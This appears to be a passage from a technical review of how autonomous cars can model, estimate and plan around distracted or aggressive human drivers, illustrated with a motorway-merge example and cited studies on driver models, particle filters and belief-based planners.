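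Jami and colleagues simulated 150 drivers on a crowded two-kilometre loop and modelled 3% of them as distracted by letting them see only a very short distance. The runs averaged 42 collisions. Distraction caused 81% of them and aggressive driving 17%, and the rest were pile-ups. Aggressive drivers made up 18% of the traffic and were involved in a third of the collisions, whereas conservative drivers made up 38% and were involved in 16%. An aggressive driver was therefore about four times as likely as a conservative one to be in a collision. The 81% figure reflects how badly the simulated distracted drivers see, so it cannot be used to estimate the share of real crashes that distraction causes.

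A fixed reaction delay $\tau$ makes a driver respond equally late to every event. A driver using a phone, however, reacts promptly while watching the road and may not react for several seconds after looking down. A constant $\tau$ that averages the two is too long while the driver is watching the road and too short while they are looking at the phone.

It also leaves out any attempt by the driver to compensate. Kashifi (2025), in *Modelling Intra-driver Behavioral Adaptation through Risk Sensitivity and Regime Transitions*, builds on a psychological theory in which drivers adjust speed and distance to keep the task manageable. On this account, a risk-averse driver who takes a phone call slows down and drops back, and a risk-taking driver carries on as before. Kashifi's version of the IDM calculates one acceleration for an open road, one for following and one for adapting to a difficult task,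 and the driver uses the lowest. The third is

$$\dot v = a_{\max}\left[1 - \frac{1}{1-r}\left(\frac{vT}{s}\right)^{k}\right],$$

where $r$ is the driver's sensitivity to risk, from 0 up to but not including 1, and $k$ sets how abruptly they adapt. Here $T$ is the time gap the driver wants, and $vT/s$ measures how demanding the driving is. When this term governs, the steady gap is $vT/(1-r)^{1/k}$. Kashifi's own formula for steady traffic corresponds to $k = 1$. In that case, a driver at 25 m/s who wants a gap of 1.2 seconds settles at 37.5 metres with $r = 0.2$ and at 150 metres with $r = 0.8$, the two values of $r$ that Kashifi uses to illustrate risk-taking and risk-averse drivers. A larger $k$ brings the two gaps closer together.

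However, the formula has no term for the phone. The demand $vT/s$ depends only on speed and spacing, so with fixed parameters the driver leaves the same gap with or without a call. To represent a call, a modeller has to change $r$ or $T$ while it lasts. Kashifi calibrated the model on simulator runs with both normal and distracted driving, which can show how much these values should change. If careful drivers do drop back when distracted, an autonomous car could mistake the larger gap for a courteous invitation to merge.

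### Switching between attentive and distracted

A second approach has the driver switch at random between two states, attentive and distracted. *HMIway-env*, by Gopinath, DeCastro and colleagues, uses a Markov chain, in which the chance of each next state depends only on the present one. At every step, an attentive driver becomes distracted with probability $\beta$, and a distracted driver becomes attentive again with probability $\alpha$. An attentive driver chooses whether to speed up, slow down, keep speed, move left or move right. A distracted driver repeats the last action, so someone who loses concentration while speeding up keeps speeding up.

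Astarita and Giofré use a simpler version, in which a distracted driver keeps their current speed for a set time. They project that driver's path across the paths of the other cars and add up the energy of any crashes to measure how dangerous the road is. The method also captures crashes that ordinary simulators miss, such as those caused by a driver running a red light or leaving the road.

The chain's two probabilities determine how much of the time a driver is distracted. In the long run, drivers must enter the distracted state as often as they leave it. If $p$ is the share of time spent distracted, then $(1-p)\beta = p\alpha$, which gives

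$$p = \frac{\beta}{\alpha + \beta}.$$

In one setting, Gopinath and colleagues use $\alpha = 0.8$ and $\beta = 0.2$. Without alerts, the driver is distracted 20% of the time, and each spell of distraction lasts $1/\alpha = 1.25$ steps on average.

With those values, attentive and distracted drivers have the same 20% chance of being distracted at the next step, because $1 - 0.8 = 0.2$. The next state therefore doesn't depend on the present one, and only 4% of distracted spells last three steps or more. The next state is also independent of the present one in the other setting, 0.6 and 0.4, because those values also add up to 1. Real distraction tends to persist, since a driver who is halfway through typing a message will probably still be typing it a moment later. The chain can represent this with different values. With $\alpha = 0.2$ and $\beta = 0.05$, the driver is still distracted 20%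 of the time, but the average distracted spell lasts five steps.

The model cannot represent a distracted driver who drifts slowly towards the line and then corrects, which is one of the clues an outside observer can see. Its actions are whole manoeuvres, so a distracted driver either keeps to the lane or repeats a lane change, and different numbers would not fix this. The chain also has no state for a half-attentive driver, such as one deep in conversation with their eyes on the road.

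Gopinath and colleagues built the tool to study alerts for the driver. The distracted driver sits in the car that issues the alerts, and the surrounding cars follow the ordinary IDM. When the driver accepts an alert, the chance of becoming distracted falls by $\gamma$ and the chance of recovering rises by $\gamma$ for a set number of steps. A fully receptive driver, with $\gamma = 1$, cannot become distracted while the alert lasts. An autonomous car cannot alert the driver in the next lane, but it can use the same chain without the alerts to predict that driver's behaviour.

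To check whether the simulated driving looked distracted, they showed eight short clips to 500 people with US driving licences. The clips showed cars as coloured rectangles, and covered two levels of caution and four values of $\beta$. Viewers rated how distracted the driver appeared, from 1 for not at all to 4 for very. The average ratings were:

| Driver's caution | $\beta = 0$ | $\beta = 0.2$ | $\beta = 0.4$ | $\beta = 0.6$ |
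|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 2.07 | 1.50 | 3.01 | 3.37 |
| High | 1.67 | 3.23 | 3.14 | 3.14 |

Gopinath and colleagues conclude that perceived distraction increases with $\beta$. That holds for the average of the two rows, which rises from 1.87 to 3.26, but not within either row. Viewers thought the less cautious driver looked more attentive at $\beta = 0.2$ than with no distraction. There was only one clip for each combination, so a single awkward moment could shift a rating. Viewers also rated the cautious driver at $\beta = 0.2$ as one of the riskiest, apparently because of how it changed lanes. The study is modest evidence that heavy distraction in the model looks like distraction to other people. It did not compare the clips with real distracted driving.

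### Less weight on avoiding a collision

A planner that predicts drivers from a weighted cost can conveniently represent inattention by reducing the weight on collisions, since this requires no extra components. Sadigh and colleagues used a version of this method when they had an autonomous car edge towards another driver to see how that driver would react.

Lowering the safety weight also describes an aggressive driver. In the earlier merging example, which uses invented costs, yielding has a safety cost of 0.1 and an efficiency cost of 0.6, while pressing on has 0.7 and 0.2. A driver who puts a weight of 0.7 on safety and 0.3 on efficiency yields. If the modeller makes this driver inattentive by lowering only the safety weight, the driver switches to pressing on once that weight falls below 0.2. At 0.2, safety counts for two-thirds as much as efficiency, which is the same ratio at which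 an aggressive driver switches, so the model no longer distinguishes the two drivers.

Aggressive and inattentive drivers behave quite differently on the road. An aggressive driver who has seen the autonomous car but doesn't care about it may speed up to close the gap or swerve around it, while an inattentive driver who hasn't seen it will do neither. Sounding the horn alerts the inattentive driver to the car but gives the aggressive driver no new information. Modelling inattentiveness as a low safety weight also gets the timing wrong, because a driver with a low safety weight still reacts instantly to whatever they do care about.

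Jami and colleagues note that inattention need not mean carelessness. A driver who has looked away from the road ahead to check a mirror or watch for a pedestrian may care a great deal about avoiding a collision. Encoding inattention as carelessness places it in the policy, rather than in observation and updating, in the breakdown by Brown and colleagues. This encoding may still give a usable forecast for a second or two if the planner only needs to predict that the driver won't make room.

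### Glances and accumulating evidence

Psychologists have a more detailed account of why reactions are late. In an evidence accumulation model, a driver gathers noisy evidence that they need to act, and acts when the total reaches a threshold. Bontje, van Waveren and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Move*, reviewed 28 publications that apply such models to traffic. The common form is

$$dE = m(t)\,dt + \sigma\,dW,$$

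where $E$ is the evidence so far, $m(t)$ is the strength of the evidence at that moment, and $\sigma\,dW$ is random noise. For braking, the evidence usually comes from looming, the growth of the image of the car ahead as it gets closer. Some versions accumulate only the part of the looming that the driver did not expect.

A glance away from the road weakens the evidence a driver receives but may not cut it off, since people notice some things from the corner of the eye. Bontje and colleagues report that Svärd and colleagues tested this in 2021 on real crashes and near-crashes, and found that their braking model fitted better when looming kept accumulating at a reduced weight during off-road glances.

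Suppose, using invented numbers and no noise, that the threshold is 1 and the car ahead brakes so that evidence builds up at 1 unit per second. A driver who is watching brakes after 1 second. Another driver looks away for 2 seconds just as the braking starts, taking in evidence at 30% of the normal rate. This driver has 0.6 units on looking up and brakes 0.4 seconds later, at 2.4 seconds. If the car ahead brakes so hard that evidence arrives twice as fast, the watching driver brakes after 0.5 seconds and the distracted one after 1.7 seconds, before the glance would have ended. A fixed delay would give the same reaction time whether the car ahead braked gently or hard.

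Bontje and colleagues found several comparisons in which accumulation described the timing of responses better than a fixed delay or a simple threshold did. In one, removing accumulation from a model of collision avoidance made it react much faster than people do. However, in a study of brake timing, accumulation performed better than a looming threshold but worse than an ordinary statistical regression. An early accumulation model also braked too soon behind stationary cars.

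Most of the studies that estimated parameters pooled their participants, so their estimates describe an average driver. This weakness matters more for a planner, because a disposition parameter has to capture how drivers differ from one another. Most of the models had also not been tested on new data. Of the 28 publications, 23 shared at least one author with the review, so the field's results come largely from one circle of researchers.

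The same framework can represent a driver who is looking at the road while thinking about something else. In a 2026 study covered in the review, mental load in pedestrians deciding when to cross was best modelled as a weaker response to the evidence. If the same holds for drivers, a modeller could lower the weight on looming even when the driver's eyes are on the road.

These models require the timing of the driver's glances away from the road as an input. *Predicting Multitasking in Manual and Automated Driving with Optimal Supervisory Control* (Jokinen, Ebel and Kujala, 2025) predicts that timing. Its simulated driver has to find an item on an in-car screen while staying in lane. During a glance at the screen, the driver relies on a mental estimate of the car's position, which becomes more uncertain with every tenth of a second. As the uncertainty grows, the expected driving outcome gets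 worse. A supervising program, trained by trial and error, weighs that outcome against the value of finishing the search and returns the driver's eyes to the road when looking back is worth more. Moving the eyes takes 0.2 seconds in each direction, so very short glances are inefficient.

Because the glance length follows from this trade-off, it changes with driving conditions. Jokinen and colleagues fitted the model to a simulator experiment at 60 and 120 km/h, then compared it, without refitting, with 27,676 episodes of touchscreen use in more than 100 Mercedes-Benz test vehicles. In both the model and the real cars, glances became shorter as speed rose and longer when lane-keeping assistance was on. The model accounted for 97% of the variation in average glance length across speeds and assistance settings, although its glances were somewhat too long with the assistance and too short without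 it.

The weight the supervisor puts on driving relative to the screen could naturally serve as the model's disposition parameter. A driver with a lower weight should take longer glances at the screen, but Jokinen and colleagues tuned one value for all drivers. Their simulated road has no other traffic, so the model cannot predict whether a driver will look up because a car is signalling beside them.

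### Generating realistic crashes

In *Model-Based Generation of Representative Rear-End Crash Scenarios Across the Full Severity Range*, Wu, Flannagan and colleagues (2024) combined a car-following formula with a glance model to simulate crashes for testing driver assistance and automated driving. They used a modified IDM for the following driver's acceleration but replaced its braking, the part that makes the IDM so safe, with Svärd and colleagues' model of when and how hard a driver brakes. In each run, the driver's eyes stay off the road for a randomly drawn time after the cars come within 5 seconds of colliding.

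Wu and colleagues also had to model a type of crash that late braking does not explain. In 9.2% of the crashes in their reference data, both cars were standing still until the driver behind pulled away and hit the car in front. They reproduced this by having the driver behind ignore the car in front and accelerate at 1.8 m/s². A distracted driver in HMIway-env repeats the last action, so a stationary car would stay where it was and could not crash this way.

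They ran simulations from many starting conditions, kept 5,000 that ended in a crash at about the right moment, and weighted them to match data from real crashes. Of 61 statistical comparisons with the reference data, 59 showed no significant difference. Crash severity is a better check because the final weighting did not target it, and it also showed no significant difference. The two mismatches arose because the modified IDM accelerates less aggressively than some real drivers and does not move off when the car in front is very close. The braking model's parameters came from only 13 recorded events.

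This is good evidence that an IDM with its braking replaced can produce realistic rear-end crashes. It provides little evidence of how often an inattentive driver crashes, because Wu and colleagues discarded the runs in which nothing happened. A planner on the ramp needs that probability because it has to estimate how likely the driver beside it is to react in time, starting from an ordinary moment when a crash is improbable.

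### Using these models from outside the car

The most detailed driver models depend on knowing where the driver is looking. Lu, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Active Sensing Shapes Real-World Decision-Making through Dynamic Evidence Accumulation*, modelled lane changes and car following using more than 370 minutes of real driving and a record of the drivers' eye movements. In their model, whichever car the driver is looking at contributes more evidence to the decision. A driver considering a lane change may therefore be swayed by the car ahead in the next lane while a more important one approaches from behind. The model reproduced how often drivers changed lanes slightly better than an older model that also uses gaze, with a mean squared error of 0.021 against 0.024. An autonomous car usually cannot see where another driver is looking, so its planner would have to guess the input that distinguishes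 this model from a simpler one.

Even a clear view of a driver's eyes would leave some doubt about whether the driver is paying attention. *Inattentional Blindness with Augmented Reality HUDS* (2025), an on-road study, used a separate category for drivers who looked at a brake light but did not respond.

Glance research can still supply parameter values for a model that does not need gaze data. *Visual and Cognitive Demands of a Large Language Model-Powered In-vehicle Conversational Agent* (2026) measured an average glance of 0.70 seconds in one task with a voice assistant, well under the 2-second limit in US guidelines. In a two-state chain with steps of 0.1 seconds, an average spell of 0.70 seconds requires $\alpha \approx 0.14$. If the driver is distracted 20% of the time, $\beta$ is then about 0.036. About one spell in 22 would last longer than 2 seconds. At 25 m/s, a car travels 17.5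 metres during an average glance. If a driver with a 1.6-second reaction time looks away for 0.7 seconds just as the leader brakes, and notices nothing during the glance, the total delay is 2.3 seconds. That is too long even for a time gap of 2.0 seconds.

The best compromise for the driver beside the ramp is probably a chain with persistent spells of inattention, followed by a reaction delay once the driver looks up. It models inattentiveness separately from aggressiveness and produces the late responses that an autonomous car can observe. The values above suit one task in one study, and a driver who is texting may look away for much longer, so these values are better used as a starting point than as a description of any particular driver.

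## How can a car estimate these parameters from what it sees?

An autonomous car on the ramp can use a model of aggressiveness or inattention only if it has parameter values for the driver alongside. Engineers can fit these values offline, using recordings of many drivers, before the car goes on the road. The car can also estimate them online, while it watches one driver.

Values fitted offline describe the drivers in the recordings. Brown and colleagues note that these values usually stay fixed once the car is in use, so an unusually aggressive driver gets the same forecast as everyone else. Values estimated online can describe a driver who isn't in the recordings, but the car has to compute them in real time from what it has seen so far. Some models fit the starting belief offline and then update it online. The starting belief could also depend on the traffic, since *Understanding traffic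 flow evolution in mixed autonomy traffic* trains a model to produce IDM values that suit the current conditions.

### Updating a belief about one driver

With a short list of driver types, the car can apply Bayes' rule directly. If $b_{t-1}(k)$ is the probability of type $k$ before the latest observation $o_t$, the new probability is

$$b_t(k) = \frac{P(o_t \mid k)\, b_{t-1}(k)}{\sum_j P(o_t \mid j)\, b_{t-1}(j)}.$$

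*SUMMIT* (2019), a simulator of dense urban traffic, uses this rule with two types of road user, distracted ones who ignore the autonomous car and attentive ones who cooperate to avoid a collision. At each step, the software predicts how each type would move, compares the predictions with the actual movement, and raises the probability of the type whose prediction fits better.

A list of types is less suitable for a parameter such as desired speed, which can take any value in a range. A particle filter covers the range with a large set of guesses, or particles. Suppose a driver at 25 m/s has an open road ahead, and the autonomous car needs to estimate their desired speed. With invented measurements, and the normal driver's IDM values for everything else, one round goes like this:

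1. Sample the guesses. The filter starts with 300, of which 100 put the desired speed at 27.8 m/s, 100 at 33.3 and 100 at 38.9.
2. Predict the motion. The IDM converts each guess into an acceleration, which is 0.48, 0.96 or 1.16 m/s².
3. Weight each guess by its fit. The car measures an acceleration of 1.0 m/s². If real accelerations scatter around the IDM's output in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.3 m/s², the weights are 0.23, 0.99 and 0.87.
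4. Resample. The filter draws 300 new guesses from the old ones in proportion to their weights. On average, 33 will be at 27.8 m/s, 142 at 33.3 and 125 at 38.9.

This round has removed most of the slowest guesses but has hardly separated the guesses of 33.3 and 38.9 m/s, because drivers with those desired speeds accelerate at almost the same rate when travelling at 25 m/s. The filter then repeats the process with the next measurement.

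### Tests on motorway recordings

Bhattacharyya, Senanayake and colleagues (2020), in *Online Parameter Estimation for Human Driver Behavior Prediction*, tested a particle filter on two sets of recordings. NGSIM covers a busy American highway, and HighD is drone footage of faster, freer traffic in Germany. For each driver, they estimated the desired speed and how much the driver's acceleration varies at random around the IDM's output. They kept the other IDM parameters at preset values.

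Their filter compares predicted and actual positions rather than accelerations. Repeated resampling can leave a filter with copies of only a few guesses, so they also randomly shift some of the best-fitting guesses, by up to 0.5 m/s in desired speed.

They took 15 scenes from each set, with 20 cars per scene, and simulated 5 seconds of driving with the estimated values. The table gives the position error at the end, in metres:

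| Method | NGSIM | HighD |
|---|---|---|
| IDM with filtered values | 5.90 | 8.02 |
| Every car keeps its speed | 6.24 | 2.42 |
| IDM fitted offline | 7.34 | 35.13 |
| Neural network trained to imitate drivers | 10.42 | 13.63 |
| Every car accelerates at 1 m/s² | 12.64 | 11.01 |
| IDM with default values | 27.78 | 18.30 |

On NGSIM, the filter was the most accurate method, but it was only 0.34 metres better than assuming that nobody changes speed, and both errors have a reported spread of about 2 metres. On HighD, the constant-speed assumption was more than three times as accurate as the filter. Bhattacharyya and colleagues suggest that the preset time gap and minimum distance may explain the filter's poor result there.

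The offline fit shows the risk of applying one set of values to a different population. Its desired speed was 17.8 m/s, which worked fairly well on the slow American highway. In Germany, where people drove much faster, the simulated cars were 35 metres from the real ones after 5 seconds.

Cars that kept a constant speed repeatedly collided on NGSIM, while the filtered IDM cars never did. The IDM prevented these collisions, not the filter, since the IDM with default values had none either. Bhattacharyya and colleagues also don't describe using a separate stretch of driving for the test, so the errors may partly measure how well the filter reproduces motion it has already processed, whereas a planner needs to predict future motion.

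The filter took 30 seconds on an eight-core desktop processor to converge for a 5-second scene with 20 cars, which is six times too slow for real time. If the work divides evenly among the cars, each car needs 0.3 seconds of computation per second of driving, so the same machine could follow about three cars in real time. Three might be enough on the ramp, but the filter estimated only two parameters, and a filter generally needs many more guesses as the number of parameters grows.

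### Estimating how drivers respond to a merge

The same group's *A Hybrid Rule-Based and Data-Driven Approach to Driver Modeling through Particle Filtering* also estimated the cooperation level, which determines whether a driver yields. It used 15 recorded merging scenes with 87 vehicles. Simulated drivers using the particle filter's estimates stayed closer to the recorded paths than three alternatives and never collided. Ordinary IDM drivers often collided because they ignored merging cars, and drivers set to maximum cooperation slowed almost to a standstill.

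The researchers then showed real and simulated merges to 21 people, who identified them correctly about 56% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, so the simulated traffic looked fairly realistic. However, the method draws simulated drivers from one distribution that pools estimates from many drivers, so the test provides little evidence about whether the filter can identify a single unfamiliar driver's disposition.

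More recent estimators do track individual drivers. *SocialTraj* (2025) estimates each driver's social value orientation as an angle, where zero represents pure self-interest. In one recorded NGSIM merge, it started both drivers' angles near zero and revised them as the cars changed speed. *An Evolutionary Game-Theoretic Merging Decision-Making Considering Social Acceptance for Autonomous Driving* (2025) represents driving style as a weight and adjusts it when the other driver's change of speed differs from the prediction.

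Such estimates are hard to verify because a recording of a car's path doesn't include the driver's true orientation or style. Researchers can check only whether an estimate improves the forecast. Bhattacharyya and colleagues hoped to use recordings with labelled driving styles in future tests.

### Scores from summary features

An approach that needs less computation skips the driver model and calculates a score from a few features of the motion. *Brain-Inspired Modelling and Decision-making for Human-Like Autonomous Driving* (Hang, Zhang and Lv, 2022) uses speed and yaw rate, which is how quickly the car's heading changes. It sorts each into five overlapping levels, from very small to very large, so a speed can be partly medium and partly large. A table of 25 fuzzy rules then assigns a label to each pair of levels. For example, medium speed is labelled normal with a small yaw rate and aggressive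 with a large one. Blending the rules that apply gives an aggressiveness between 0 and 1.

This method needs very little computation and can identify a driver who swerves between lanes. It is less useful on the ramp, because a driver going straight ahead has a very small yaw rate, and the rules then give "normal" at most, whatever the speed level. Someone who accelerates in a straight line to close the gap would therefore not count as aggressive unless their speed exceeded the top of the scale.

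Cheung, Bera and colleagues, in *Classifying Driver Behaviors for Autonomous Vehicle Navigation*, based their score on what people consider aggressive. They turned recordings of a Californian freeway into video and asked 100 people to rate a highlighted car on six adjectives, including aggressive, reckless and careful, using a seven-point scale. They fitted a model to predict these ratings from features of the car's path. For drivers left out of the fit, its predictions for "aggressive" were off by 0.75 points on average.

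Driving faster than nearby cars raised the aggressive rating most, with a weight of 4.04, followed by drifting within the lane, at 1.63. Average speed had a weight of −0.82, so for a given speed relative to other cars, a higher average speed slightly lowered the rating. Under the fuzzy rules, the score rises with speed, so they would tend to give everyone on a fast road a higher score.

A single underlying score accounted for 73% of the variation in the six ratings. This gives some support for describing drivers with one aggressiveness number, but a strong common factor is unsurprising because the adjectives were mostly near-synonyms or opposites. None of them described distraction, so someone who drifts in their lane while reading a message would get a higher aggressiveness score. This does no harm in Cheung and colleagues' navigation software, which uses the score to keep its distance from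 risky drivers, since aggressive and distracted drivers should both be given extra room. The confusion matters when merging, because the two kinds of driver respond differently.

### Different parameters, same driving

Sometimes different parameter values produce the same driving, and a better algorithm can't tell them apart from that driving alone. A model's parameters are identifiable if only one set of values could have produced the observed motion. Wang, Delle Monache and Work (2021) proved in *Identifiability of car-following dynamics* that an observer with perfect data could recover the IDM's values in almost all conditions. An important exception is steady following behind a car at constant speed.

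The normal driver in the IDM has a desired speed of 33.3 m/s and a time gap of 1.5 seconds, and keeps a steady gap of 48 metres at 25 m/s. Two other drivers with the same jam distance would keep the same gap: one with a desired speed of 38.9 m/s and a time gap of 1.66 seconds, and one with a desired speed of 27.8 m/s and a time gap of 1.05 seconds. As long as the vehicle ahead of them held its speed, an autonomous car could not tell the three drivers apart, however long it observed them. They would behave differently as soon as the road ahead cleared.

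Measurement error makes this worse. Wang and colleagues searched for pairs of IDM drivers who were hard to tell apart even when the car in front changed speed. In one simulated pair, the two drivers' gaps to the car in front typically differed by no more than a millimetre, although one driver had a jam distance of 10.6 metres and the other 8.4 metres. The researchers considered the two sets of parameter values close enough to call the IDM identifiable with perfect data. With realistic measurement errors, values much further apart fit equally well, and they concluded that the IDM is then not identifiable in practice.

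A merge also provides very little data. In the particle filter example, the two lower guesses differ by about 0.5 m/s² in acceleration. That difference changes a car's position by 2.5 millimetres after a tenth of a second and by 25 centimetres after a full second. If a sensor takes ten readings a second, each new reading therefore adds almost no information about the driver.

### Aggressive or inattentive?

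An aggressive driver and a distracted one may both hold their speed beside a merging car, so telling them apart usually takes a second observation. In the following example, which uses invented numbers, the car first assumes that most drivers are attentive and will yield. It then sees a driver hold speed before speeding up to close the gap.

| Driver | Starting belief | Chance of holding speed | Belief after | Chance of speeding up | Belief after |
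|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive and yielding | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| Aggressive | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.41 | 0.60 | 0.89 |
| Inattentive | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.23 | 0.05 | 0.04 |

Bayes' rule in the form of odds shows why the second observation separates the last two drivers so much better than the first:

$$\frac{P(\text{aggressive} \mid o)}{P(\text{inattentive} \mid o)} = \frac{P(o \mid \text{aggressive})}{P(o \mid \text{inattentive})} \times \frac{P(\text{aggressive})}{P(\text{inattentive})}.$$

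The odds that the driver is aggressive rather than inattentive start at 2 to 1. Holding speed multiplies them by 0.8/0.9, which gives about 1.8 to 1. Inattention would become the likelier explanation only after six independent observations of this kind. Speeding up multiplies the odds by 12, leaving little doubt that the driver is aggressive.

The car needs to tell aggressive drivers from inattentive ones because it should drop back for an aggressive driver but can merge ahead of an inattentive one if the gap is already long enough. Mistaking an inattentive driver for an aggressive one wastes a usable gap, while the opposite mistake puts the car into a gap the driver is about to close. The car can wait for more evidence or try to prompt a revealing reaction, but at 25 m/s each second of waiting uses up 25 metres of ramp.

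A filter can also become far too confident by counting the same evidence repeatedly. If the driver holds speed for one second and the sensors report ten times, a careless filter treats the reports as ten independent observations, even though they all reflect a single decision or a single failure to look. In the example above, this would lower the probability of a yielding driver from 0.70 to about one in 800,000 and raise the probability of inattention to 0.62. Zhang, Wu and Sun (2025) acknowledge a related problem in *Markov Regime-Switching Intelligent Driver Model for Interpretable Car-Following Behavior*. Their model treats errors at successive moments as independent, although the errors of car-following models tend to persist.

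The estimate also depends on which driver types the software can choose from. *SUMMIT* has a distracted type and an attentive type but no aggressive one. If a driver sees the autonomous car and refuses to yield, the closest match is "distracted", so the software would expect them to carry on as though the car weren't there. It wouldn't expect them to speed up to block the car, because neither type behaves that way.

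### Looking at the driver

The car could distinguish the two explanations much faster if it could see the driver's head. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the driver has held speed once and the car then sees that their head is down. If the chance of a lowered head is 0.6 for an inattentive driver and 0.05 for the others, the probability of inattention rises from 0.23 to 0.78.

Gaze estimation normally relies on a camera inside the driver's car. *Driver Gaze Target Identification via Gaze Estimation and Structured Driving Scene Understanding* (2026) uses one camera facing the driver and another facing the road to identify which object the driver is looking at, but an autonomous car in the next lane has no access to either camera.

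A driver's eyes are hard to read even at close range. Fridman, Langhans and colleagues (2015) list sunglasses, reflections from glasses, poor lighting and motion blur as obstacles in *Driver Gaze Region Estimation Without Using Eye Movement*. They instead used the arrangement of facial features to decide which of six regions a driver was looking towards, and were right 91.4% of the time with 50 drivers on real roads. A camera outside the car would also have to cope with distance and reflections from the windows, so it would probably be less accurate. But the planner wouldn't need to distinguish six regions, because even a rough judgement of whether the head is up or down would help.

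### Drivers who change

Bhattacharyya and colleagues assume that a driver's parameters stay fixed while the filter estimates them, and admit this may not be realistic. *An Evolutionary Game-Theoretic Merging Decision-Making Considering Social Acceptance for Autonomous Driving* also assumes that a driver's style never changes with circumstances.

Zhang and colleagues found that real driving is more variable. They took 100 pairs of cars from HighD, each recorded for more than 50 seconds, and modelled the following driver as switching among five sets of IDM values. The time gap was 0.44 seconds in the set they call aggressive following and 1.60 seconds in cautious following. One driver switched among cautious following, steady following and slow cruising in congestion within about a minute. A driver who looks aggressive for a few seconds may therefore be driving that way only temporarily.

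Bayes' rule can allow for such changes by adding the probability $P(j \to k)$ that a driver moves from state $j$ to state $k$ between observations:

$$b_t(k) \propto P(o_t \mid k) \sum_j P(j \to k)\, b_{t-1}(j).$$

The difference is large when a driver's attention returns. Suppose a driver has a 20% chance of being distracted at the outset. Once a second, the car checks whether they respond to a small change in the traffic, which an attentive driver does 80% of the time and a distracted one 20% of the time. The driver misses five changes, then looks up and responds to the next three. The table compares a filter that assumes the driver never changes with one that allows a 5% chance of losing attention and a 20% chance of regaining it each second:

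| Observation | Probability of distraction, fixed driver | Probability of distraction, changeable driver |
|---|---|---|
| Five missed changes | 99.6% | 91% |
| First response | 98% | 41% |
| Second response | 94% | 12% |
| Third response | 80% | 4% |

The fixed filter still treats the driver as distracted three seconds after they look up, and the whole merge may last no longer than that. The reverse error is more dangerous, because a planner relying on the fixed filter would pull out in front of someone who isn't looking. If the driver responds to five changes, then looks down at a phone and misses three, the fixed filter puts the chance of distraction at under 2%, while the other filter puts it at 75%.

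Brown and colleagues describe the same weakness in estimators of drivers' intentions, which can have trouble "forgetting" old evidence when a driver changes their mind. They discuss the alternative of recomputing the estimate from only the most recent observations, but this can make it too sensitive to noise. A filter that allows for change involves a similar trade-off, because a higher switching probability makes it detect real changes sooner but also react faster to noise.

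Zhang and colleagues' method can't run in traffic as it stands, because it uses the whole recording, including what happens later, and thousands of rounds of random sampling. But one part of the calculation works forward through time using only past observations. A car could learn the sets of IDM values and the switching probabilities offline, then run just that part on the road.

*Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* (2026) uses a particle filter, with guesses that can drift over time, to track four parameters of a driver's cognitive state after the car hands back control. It infers them from the car's path. The method was applied to the car's own driver, but an outside observer can also see the path, so it might work for drivers of other cars.

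A full estimate would track how distractible the driver is separately from whether they are distracted now. The simulated HMIway-env drivers in *Learning Latent Traits for Simulated Cooperative Driving Tasks* (2022) have both. The two need very different amounts of observation. With the switching probabilities used above, a driver loses attention about once every 25 seconds. In ten minutes behind the same vehicle, an autonomous car could see about 24 lapses and estimate their frequency reasonably well. In a three-second merge it will usually see none begin, so its estimate of distractibility has to come almost entirely from the offline fit.

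## How does a planner act on an uncertain estimate, and what does it gain?

Suppose the autonomous car on the ramp has observed the driver beside it for a few seconds and estimates a 60% probability that they are timid and a 40% probability that they are aggressive. The car could choose a manoeuvre by ignoring this estimate, acting on the average, or weighing both possibilities, and these methods can lead to opposite choices. Sunberg and Kochenderfer compared five planners on their simulated freeway. All five used versions of the same search method, so their results differed mostly because of how they handled uncertainty.

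### Five planners at one merge

A small example shows how the five differ. The human driver is 4 seconds from the merge point, and the autonomous car is 1.8 seconds from it. Under the Cooperative IDM, a timid driver with $\psi = 0$ yields and an aggressive driver with $\psi = 1$ does not. The example uses invented values. Merging ahead is worth 10 points if the driver yields and −20 if they don't, and dropping back is worth 2 points either way.

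The car can also delay the decision for one second. It loses 1 point if it holds its speed, which reveals nothing about the driver, and 1.5 points if it edges towards the line, which makes the driver reveal their type. The table gives each planner's score for each action, and then the average result of the action it chooses.

| Planner | Merge ahead | Drop back | Hold speed | Edge over | Average result |
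|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is normal | 10 | 2 | 9 | 8.5 | −2 |
| All variation is noise | −5 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Mean of the belief | 10 | 2 | 9 | 8.5 | −2 |
| QMDP | −2 | 2 | 5.8 | 5.3 | 1 |
| POMCPOW | −2 | 2 | 1 | 5.3 | 5.3 |

The planner that assumes every driver is normal sets this driver's $\psi$ to 0.5. A driver with that value would yield, because 1.8 seconds is less than half of 4, so the planner merges at once.

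The noise-only planner has the correct overall distribution of driver types, but redraws each driver's type at every step of its search. If half of all drivers are timid, merging scores $0.5 \times 10 - 0.5 \times 20 = -5$, so the planner drops back. It assigns no value to edging over to see how a driver reacts, because in its model that reaction doesn't help predict what the driver will do next.

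The mean planner reduces the belief to a single average driver with $\psi = 0.4$. That driver would yield, so the planner merges as if yielding were certain. But no driver in the example has $\psi = 0.4$, and there is a 40% chance that the real driver will not yield.

QMDP scores each action separately for each possible driver type, then averages the scores, weighted by the belief. The method assumes that the driver's type will be known after one step, whatever the car does. For holding speed, it therefore predicts 10 points with a timid driver or 2 with an aggressive one, minus a 1-point penalty, for a weighted average of 5.8. But holding speed reveals nothing about the driver, so the car has to drop back a second later and earns a total of 1 point.

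POMCPOW updates its belief about the driver at each step of its search. If the car held its speed, the planner would still have only 60% confidence in its estimate, so dropping back would remain the best choice. The planner chooses to edge over because that would resolve the uncertainty.

The last three planners differ in where the belief $b$ enters the calculation. Let $Q_{\text{MDP}}(s,a)$ be the value of action $a$ in state $s$ if nothing about the state were hidden. Then they choose

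$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{Mean:}\quad & \arg\max_a\ Q_{\text{MDP}}\bigl(\mathbb{E}_b[s],\,a\bigr)\\
\text{QMDP:}\quad & \arg\max_a\ \mathbb{E}_b\bigl[Q_{\text{MDP}}(s,a)\bigr]\\
\text{Full belief:}\quad & \arg\max_a\ \mathbb{E}_b\bigl[R(s,a) + \gamma V(b')\bigr]
\end{aligned}
$$

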